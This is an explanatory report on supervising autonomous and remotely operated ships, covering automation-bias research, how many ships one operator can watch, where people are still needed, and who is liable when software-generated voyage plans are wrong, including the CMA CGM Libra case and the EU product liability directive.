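Confidence scores seem much less useful. Pharmer and colleagues gave 72 psychology students a collision-avoidance aid that was right in 28 of 32 cases. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid considered made the students more likely to follow it, and they manoeuvred more safely than students in the earlier study. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same pattern for people choosing between two plans for uncrewed vehicles with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. A label such as "97% safe" is therefore a poor substitute for showing the draught and the clearance.

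These results come from simpler tasks than approving a berth-to-berth plan. A review of 17 studies, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found six in which people responded to a machine's proposals, and the ones it describes involved uncrewed vehicles and air traffic control. Researchers could fairly easily test plan approval directly by giving masters complete plans, some with known faults, and comparing approval screens.

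### How well people supervise ships

People have had trouble supervising automated ships for decades. In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, after its satellite receiver lost its signal. The investigators faulted the officers for missing repeated signs of the problem, but Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) point out in *On Your Watch* that research had shown people to be poor monitors of automation.

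Later work has tested mariners directly. Arholm summarises a 2018 study by Pazouki and colleagues, in which 12 people supervised ship automation that failed without an alarm. All but one of those without special training missed the failure. The sample was small, but supervisors are supposed to catch faults that raise no alarm.

The most informative experiment on remote supervision comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels from a control centre on land. The study's published dataset describes the vessels as autonomous ferries. Each person first took over when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and then had to detect another event and take over unprompted. The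 researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators and video gamers | Neither group did better overall |
| Time spent watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
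| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

The result for gamers does not mean a ROC can do without navigators. The participants dealt with short, well-defined emergencies, while a master also has to judge a whole voyage and know when a legal manoeuvre is unwise. The finding on boredom is encouraging, but 30 minutes is a small part of a normal four-hour watch.

A master on an ordinary ship faces a similar problem when the officer on watch calls for help. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to act. Nine said five minutes, and the slowest said ten. In their most stressful case, they had about 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. That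 left the average master about five minutes to act, but the slowest would have arrived too late.

Of the 37 masters who rated how well they learned what was happening in those stressful cases, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. When an ANS calls a master to an empty bridge, no officer is there to explain the problem, so the system's messages have to be much better than today's alarms.

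These figures come from memory and from a small sample, and they include the time it takes to get to the bridge. Other studies that Wróbel and colleagues cite suggest that someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to take over.

### What other kinds of automation suggest

Findings from outside shipping help explain these results, but their figures may not apply to ships. In a 1950 experiment that Arholm describes, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double steps, and their performance fell sharply after about half an hour. Watching a ship on the open ocean may be just as dull, although operators usually have other tasks.

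Later experiments in aviation found that people detect fewer failures as automation becomes more reliable. But making the automation less reliable does not seem to stop their minds from wandering. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people supervised a simulated drone whose autopilot chose the wrong way round an obstacle in either 7% or 40% of trials, and their minds wandered regardless of how reliable it was.

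The Code requires watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive but does not specify how. A ROC could give operators useful tasks, such as predicting the next ship's manoeuvre or comparing a radar position with the satellite position every 15 minutes. Shorter periods of pure monitoring would probably help too. A company should test these measures on its own operators, because extra tasks can distract them when something goes wrong.

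### How many ships can one person supervise?

MUNIN, an early European research project on uncrewed ships, suggested six ships per operator. According to Arholm, the operator would actively check each ship for five minutes and then passively watch all six for half an hour. Each ship would get five minutes of close attention an hour, and at 12 knots it would travel 11 nautical miles between checks. The project did not explain how it arrived at six or how it tested the arrangement, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

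In Arholm's experiment, 13 people supervised one, three or six ships in a Dutch simulator. Those with three or six felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. Arholm concluded that the interface did not adequately support supervising more than one ship. The groups were very small, and the interface was an early design, so a better one might raise the limit.

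More recently, Christensen and colleagues asked experts to imagine captaining ten ferries from a shore control centre. Five participants also overrode a real autonomous vessel during a sea trial. The trial was useful for improving the interface, but overriding one vessel does not show that one person can supervise ten.

A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each ship needs help once every ten hours on average, at random times, and each case takes 15 minutes. If an operator supervises n ships, the chance that another ship calls during an intervention is:

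1 − e^(−0.025 × (n − 1))

That is about 5% with three ships, 12% with six and 20% with ten. The real risk may be much higher because the calls are not always independent. A storm, a software fault or GPS interference could affect all ten ships at once. The operator therefore needs colleagues in the ROC who can take over some of the ships, and the Code requires that screens showing several ships let an operator pass on the alerts for selected ones.

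The number of ships per operator should also depend on the voyage phase. Six ships in mid-ocean may be easier to supervise than two in a busy strait. A company could set a limit for each phase and test operators at that limit. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends that operators prove their competence in simulations with faulty sensors, delayed communications, several ships and emergency handovers, rather than just by completing a course.

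### Where the voyage still needs people

At the berth, margins are small and people may be working close to the ship. A ship approaching at half a knot covers the last 50 m in a little over three minutes. Automatic docking can still work well. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes interviews with navigators on the Norwegian ships Korsvika and Vikhammer, who said they had moved from steering the ship to being a backup. One called the system "ingenious" because it could dock in fog, while another said it sometimes did "weird things". For now, a navigator should stay at the controls during docking and regularly dock by hand, because a backup who never practises will lose the skill. Supervision is also needed because an operator has to know whether anyone is standing near the mooring lines before the ship moves.

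Pilotage depends on knowledge that may not be in any database, such as how tugs work in a particular port or where local fishing boats tend to cross. A pilot also has to agree the plan with the master and may change it at short notice. Taking a master on board with the pilot would satisfy the Code's rule about persons on board. Pilots could instead advise from shore if the port allowed it and they had a reliable link to the ship and a good view of its surroundings. Until a port has tested pilotage from shore, ships should have a qualified person on board for pilotage there.

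Along the coast, the amount of supervision needed depends on how close the dangers are. On the small cargo ship's original coastal leg, the ship would reach the 10 m contour three minutes after a turn to starboard, which is about as long as the average master in the Wróbel survey needed to take over. Someone therefore has to be watching already, either on the bridge or at a remote station. On the leg half a mile farther north, the ship would take eight minutes to reach the contour, so an officer on call might be able to help. A better plan can reduce the need for constant supervision, at least where the bank is the danger.

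Supervisors have even less margin for error in dense traffic. A ship's duties to nearby vessels can conflict there, and people in the NTNU experiment did worse when they had less time and more vessels to watch. Each ship in dense traffic should therefore have its own qualified supervisor, who watches encounters as they develop rather than waiting for an alarm.

Distress calls need a human decision even where there is little other traffic. The Code requires the master to have a plan for helping people in distress, along with rescue equipment that works without a crew. Software can calculate how long a diversion would take and whether the ship has enough fuel, but the master must decide whether the ship can help, what to do on arrival, and whether going alongside a lifeboat in heavy seas would put the survivors at greater risk. Somebody then has to talk to frightened or injured people, possibly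 for days. An uncrewed cargo ship may be able to stand by, relay messages and provide shelter from the waves, but it is a poor replacement for a crew that can lift an unconscious person from the water.

### Leaving the bridge empty on the open ocean

The open ocean is the most promising place to reduce supervision. In June 2026, ABS, Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the autonomy company Avikus agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for one of Polaris's 325,000-tonne ore carriers. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), officers would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions during deep-sea passages, and the crew would stay on board.

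Polaris will use data from its ships to decide the boundary between human and automated operation, including how quickly crews respond. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, and HD Hyundai will identify the necessary changes to the ship. ABS will review safety and compare the concept with current rules. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the partners see a chance to improve safety and reduce working hours. Avikus expects the concept to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the MASS Code.

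Many ships already leave the engine room unattended at night, with an alarm to wake the duty engineer if something goes wrong. The bridge is different because the most important hazards come from outside the ship, and sensors may not detect them early enough for someone to respond.

Two cases show how much this matters. If the ore carrier and another large ship approach head-on at 14 knots each, and the radar detects the other ship at 12 miles, they will meet in about 26 minutes. A master who needs ten minutes to respond still has about 16 left. But if a small fishing boat is drifting ahead and the sensors first detect it at 3 miles, the ore carrier will reach it in about 13 minutes. The same master would have about 3 minutes left, which may be too little for such a large ship to turn clear.

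The conditions for leaving the bridge should therefore include the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect the smallest likely craft in the current sea state, not just "open ocean" and "light traffic". The ANS must also be able to start a safe manoeuvre by itself, because the person it calls may be slow to wake or not answer.

Most returns to the bridge should be planned rather than prompted by an emergency. If the ship will enter a fishing area at 04:00, the voyage plan can require an officer to be back by 03:30, which leaves half an hour to adjust to the dark, review the traffic and ask questions. The checker could reject any plan that leaves the bridge unattended in waters where the conditions are not met.

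Two legal questions remain. COLREG requires every ship to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times, and the flag state has to decide whether cameras and microphones meet this requirement. The Code's phrase "always be able and prepared to take over" is also hard to apply to a sleeping officer. A flag state could accept an officer on call if trials show that the officer consistently takes over in time. The response times Polaris plans to measure would then be evidence for approval.

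### Would less human control be safer?

One objection to this supervision is that human approval becomes a formality. Masters approve hundreds of good plans, begin to trust the software and eventually approve plans without reading them. The experiments on automation bias support this concern, as do the ECDIS warnings that crews ignored on Muros and Ovit. A meaningless approval can even do harm if designers weaken the automatic checks because they expect the master to catch mistakes.

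This is a good reason to ask masters to approve fewer things, for example by using the pre-approved corridor described earlier. Masters also need the time and authority to reject a plan. If doing so means missing a berth and explaining the delay to the company, approval may become a formality however good the screen is.

A more radical view is that ships would be safer with less human control, because studies attribute most accidents to people. Arholm cites a 2017 study by Wróbel and others, which concluded that autonomous ships would have had fewer accidents than crewed ships did. People fall asleep, misread charts and change routes without telling the master, and a machine could avoid many of these mistakes.

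But accident records leave out the accidents that crews prevented. Suppose that ships meet 10,000 dangerous situations, crews resolve 9,990 of them, and human error causes eight of the ten accidents that remain. An investigator could correctly report that people caused 80% of the accidents. If software replaced the crews and avoided all eight mistakes, but mishandled 0.2% of the situations that crews had resolved, it would cause about 20 new accidents, and the total would rise from 10 to about 22. To keep the total from rising, the software would have to resolve at least 99.92% of the situations that crews had resolved.

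Nobody seems to have counted these successes across the industry, but the survey by Wróbel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often people step in. Of the 47 masters, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times each in their careers, or roughly 420 calls in total. The most common reasons were the threat of a collision, technical faults, heavy traffic and bad weather. Asked about their most stressful call, some masters mentioned fires, which none of them had listed among the usual reasons. Designers who rely on a list of common emergencies could easily miss such cases.

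Not every call prevented an accident. The officer on watch might have managed alone, and some emergencies may have begun with a human mistake that software would not have made. But the survey also leaves out every danger that a watch officer resolved without calling the master. The figure of 420 therefore does not measure how many accidents crews prevent, but it shows that an accident database misses a large part of what they do.

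Companies operating autonomous ships could measure how well human supervision works by replaying the recorded situation from each intervention in a simulator, without the operator's action. Some replays would end in a collision or grounding, others would end safely, and a few might show that the operator made things worse. Developers of self-driving cars already use this method to study what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. The logs that the Code requires should provide much of the data, but companies would need to keep records of interventions longer than the 30-day minimum.

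## Who is responsible when a machine-made plan is wrong?

Courts do not yet seem to have decided who must pay for the salvage and damaged cargo when a ship runs aground because of a bad voyage plan written by software. The closest precedent concerns the container ship CMA CGM Libra, whose officers prepared the plan themselves.

### The grounding of CMA CGM Libra

The ship left Xiamen, China, for Hong Kong on 18 May 2011. It carried an official notice warning that many depths in and around the port were less than charted. The same notice gave a least depth of 14 m in the buoyed channel, which was enough for the ship at any tide. A careful navigator would have concluded that only the channel was safe.

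The crew did not put the warning on the chart or in the written plan. On the way out, the master decided to leave the channel, and the ship ran aground on an uncharted shoal. Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners asked the cargo owners to contribute under general average, a rule that shares the cost of saving a ship and its cargo among everyone who benefits. Some refused, arguing that the shipowners were at fault. A claim for about $800,000 reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled for the cargo owners in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021).

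The planned route was safe, but the plan was defective because it lacked a warning about the water beside the route. A checker that tested only the corridor around the route would have passed the plan. The trial judge, Sir Nigel Teare, found that the master would most likely have stayed in the channel if the warning had been on the chart. An ANS may leave its planned track, for example to avoid another ship. The planner must therefore mark unreliable depths outside the corridor as well, or the collision-avoidance system may treat that water as room to turn.

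### Why the owners lost

The contracts incorporated the Hague Rules, a 1924 treaty on carrying goods by sea. More than 95 states have ratified it or its later version, the Hague-Visby Rules. Under the Hague Rules, the carrier must exercise due diligence (reasonable care) before and at the beginning of the voyage to make the ship seaworthy. The carrier is not liable for losses caused by the "act, neglect, or default" of the master or crew in navigating the ship.

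The owners argued that this exception protected them because planning a voyage is part of navigation. The court agreed that planning is navigation, but held that the exception does not apply when a carrier's failure to make the ship seaworthy causes the loss. The usual test of seaworthiness is whether a prudent owner who knew about the defect would have corrected it before sailing. A ship that sails with a dangerously defective plan is likely to fail that test.

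The owners also argued that they had taken enough care by providing a competent crew, the right charts and a proper planning system. The court rejected this because the carrier's duty is non-delegable, meaning that a carrier who gives the work to someone else remains responsible if that person does it carelessly. In the leading precedent, the Muncaster Castle, a fitter from a reputable repair firm failed to tighten some nuts properly, and seawater damaged the cargo. The carrier was liable even though a visual inspection could not have revealed the mistake.

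These principles are now settled in English law, although courts in other countries can interpret the Hague Rules differently. According to the CML CMI Database, which summarises maritime judgments, one Court of Appeal judge thought the conclusion about a defective plan was new but followed from established principles. Under the ruling, a defect in a plan can make owners liable only if it makes the ship unseaworthy and causes the loss. The carrier then has to prove that it exercised due diligence.

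### Three ways a generated plan could go wrong

Suppose the small cargo ship from the earlier examples runs aground because its planner used a draught of 5.1 m instead of 6.8 m. The owner's liability for damaged cargo depends on how the error arose.

| What happened | Settled in English law | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| The master approved the plan before departure without noticing the error | The carrier is liable if carelessness in preparing the plan made the ship unseaworthy and caused the loss | Whether the carrier is liable if a careful master could not have seen the error |
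| The error came from the supplier's software | The carrier answers for contractors who work on making its ship seaworthy, but may not be liable for hidden defects that arose before it was responsible for the ship | Whether a software maker is more like a ship repairer or a shipbuilder |
| The system changed the plan during the voyage | The carrier is normally excused for the crew's navigational errors after departure, unless they result from its own failure to provide proper systems or a competent crew | Whether the exception covers decisions made by software |

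If the screen shows a wrong draught and the master overlooks it, the master has probably been careless, so the owner would be liable. If the screen shows only a green tick, the master may have done nothing wrong, but the owner would still have to show that everyone else involved in preparing the plan took reasonable care, including the person who should have updated the draught.

The owner might also argue that the crew could have corrected the draught in the plan before the ship reached shallow water. A defect that the crew can easily fix, such as an open porthole within reach, may not make a ship unseaworthy. But this applies only if the crew could reasonably be expected to fix the defect in time, and they are unlikely to recheck the draught once the master has approved the plan.

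The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023) reports Teare's warning that an owner can be liable for a second mate's planning error, but that liability may be less clear if software makes the same mistake. Splash247's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports his view that a software defect would presumably make the ship unseaworthy. But the owner could argue that the defect arose before the ship came within the owner's "orbit", or area of responsibility.

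The dispute would then be about whether the owner should have found the defect through careful and skilled monitoring. Baird Maritime's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* quotes Teare, who suspects that such negligence would be difficult to prove. That may be too favourable to owners, because the Hague Rules require the carrier to prove its own diligence. An owner that never tested the planner with a wrong draught might struggle to prove this.

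The comparison with a shipbuilder also works best for software that the owner buys once and leaves unchanged. A supplier that retrains the planner every month, or prepares each plan ashore, is working on a ship already in the carrier's service. That looks more like the repair work in the Muncaster Castle case, so the carrier would probably be liable for the supplier's carelessness.

In the third case, if cargo had been lost, cargo owners on Ovit would have had a stronger claim than those on Muros, because Ovit's dangerous route dated from before departure, while the officer on Muros redrew the route at sea.

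The exception for navigational fault covers the master, mariners, pilots and the carrier's servants, but does not obviously cover software. If the master carelessly approves a bad replan, the carrier can probably rely on the exception. If the ANS acts alone, the carrier may have to rely on other exceptions, such as the one for hidden defects that reasonable care would not reveal. The cargo owners could reply that the ship was unseaworthy because the planner was already faulty when it sailed. That argument is persuasive if the fault was in the original code, but weaker if it came from a bad forecast received at sea.

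This could give a company a financial reason to ask for the master's approval even when the master has no real chance to review the plan. After departure, the company might be better protected if the master carelessly approves a bad plan than if software acts without approval.

### How responsibility is divided

The Hague Rules cover only claims between carriers and cargo owners, so people injured in an accident and the owners of other ships have to rely on other laws. Maritime liability is mainly based on fault, so the outcome usually depends on who did what (Ulfbeck, *Autonomous ships and product liability under the EU directive*).

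| Party | What it is responsible for | Main limit or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Safe operation of the ship, including approval of the plan | May have been unable to see the error |
| Shipping company | A seaworthy ship, suitable software and safe procedures | May be able to recover its losses from a supplier |
| ROC operator | Competent staff, secure systems and safe handovers | Its staff may not count as the carrier's "servants" if it is a separate company |
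| Software maker | Its contract with the customer and, in some cases, injuries caused by defects | The contract may limit what it owes the shipping company |
| Classification society | Careful surveys and assessments | Courts differ on whether it owes anything to people outside its contract |
| Flag state | Approving the ship and overseeing its certificates | Usually immune from claims in other countries' courts |

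The Code allows a separate company to manage a ROC under its own safety management system. If the company's staff carelessly prepare a plan before departure, the carrier would still be responsible to the cargo owners under the Muncaster Castle principle. The carrier could then try to recover any compensation it paid from the company under their contract.

Claims against classification societies are harder to predict. In 1995, Britain's House of Lords held that a society owed no duty of care to cargo owners after its surveyor allowed the damaged bulk carrier Nicholas H to continue its voyage. The ship later sank. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the liability of the society RINA for pollution from the tanker Erika. Neither case concerned software, so a society's approval of a planner could raise new questions.

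### What the logs need to show

In the Libra case, the court could see from the paper chart that the warning was missing. A plan that exists only in software may change several times before an investigator looks at it. The company therefore needs to keep a fixed copy of every approved version, along with the information used to produce it.

Paragraph 9.10 of IMO's Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. It does not list the records needed for a voyage plan. To establish who made the mistake, they should include at least the following:

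| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Draught, its source and the time of the reading | Whether someone failed to update it or a sensor was wrong |
| Charts, forecasts and warnings received | Whether the planner had the information it needed |
| Software versions, settings and updates | Whether the supplier or the company introduced the fault |
| Result of each check and any override | Whether someone ignored a failed leg |
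| The approval screen exactly as the master saw it | Whether the master could have noticed the error |
| Times of approvals, replans and handovers | Who was in charge when the error entered the plan |

The company should save an image of the approval screen, or enough data to recreate it with the same software version. A log may prove that the planner used 5.1 m, but not that the master saw that figure.

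The minimum storage period of 30 days is too short for many disputes. Cargo owners generally have a year to sue under the Hague Rules, and a company may discover hull damage only at the next dry-docking. Companies should therefore keep planning records for several years. Storing them should be cheap because they take up far less space than video.

Access to the data is another problem. The Code provides for the flag state and marine accident investigators to obtain it, but does not mention cargo owners, injured people or the master. They may need a court order. A master facing an accusation should be able to obtain the data without depending on the company, whose interests may conflict with the master's.

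### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable, even without carelessness, for certain harm caused by defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the ship or in the cloud. The rules cover products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 9 December 2026. They could also apply to an older planner if an update or continued learning substantially changes it after that date.

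The directive entitles only individuals to compensation, although an insurer that has paid them may be able to take over the claim. If the law of an EU country governs the case, a deckhand injured in a grounding or a family whose furniture was lost in a container could claim against the maker of a defective planner. The directive does not cover damage to the cargo ship itself or to cargo used only for business, so it would not cover the $800,000 claim in the Libra case.

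For people who can use the directive, several provisions make a claim easier:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.
- A court can presume a defect or its role in the accident if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.
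- The manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- A master's failure to notice the error does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured deckhand, although an injured master's own fault might reduce the master's compensation.

The European Union lets manufacturers avoid liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. A court can presume a defect if a log is missing, but only where EU or national law requires the product to have logging equipment. The MASS Code is voluntary, so failing to follow its logging provisions would not be enough for that presumption unless a government had made them law.

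A voyage plan sent from shore may count as information, which the directive does not treat as a product. An injured person would then have to show that the software behind the plan was defective. They may still have reason to pursue the software maker, because shipowners can often cap their total liability according to the ship's tonnage, while the directive sets no such cap. *Responsabilidad por productos defectuosos en buques autónomos* (Cabañas Area, 2025) considers whether autonomous ships will lead to more product liability claims.

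### Is it fair to hold the master responsible?

Some seafarers worry that they will take the blame for software they cannot control, a concern from a forum held by the maritime union Nautilus International and quoted in MarineLink's *Algorithm Accountability* (2025). A master who cannot find out why a planner chose a route has few ways to spot a mistake, and even visible errors are easy to miss when almost every plan is sound. Friedman (2026) analyses a late draft of the Code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* and argues that the draft's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship. The master can therefore end up responsible for decisions that the software is supposed to make alone.

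One argument for holding masters responsible is that it gives them a reason to use their authority to reject a plan. If nobody at the company or on the ship had to answer for approving it, commercial pressure could easily prevail. Masters already rely on things they cannot fully examine, such as the surveys behind a chart, and being responsible for the ship does not make them negligent whenever a survey is wrong. In the Libra case, the master's carelessness cost the owners money, but the court did not order the master to pay.

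This is a good answer for cargo claims, but less reassuring for a master who faces prosecution or the loss of a professional certificate. A prosecutor could present the approval as proof that the master had checked everything. Companies should therefore state in their procedures exactly what approval covers, such as the draught, the clearances, the age of the forecast and the port's requirements. Approval should not mean that the master vouches for the planner's code or its reasons for choosing the route. If the plan used the wrong draught and the approval screen did not display it, investigators should first ask who designed and approved the screen.
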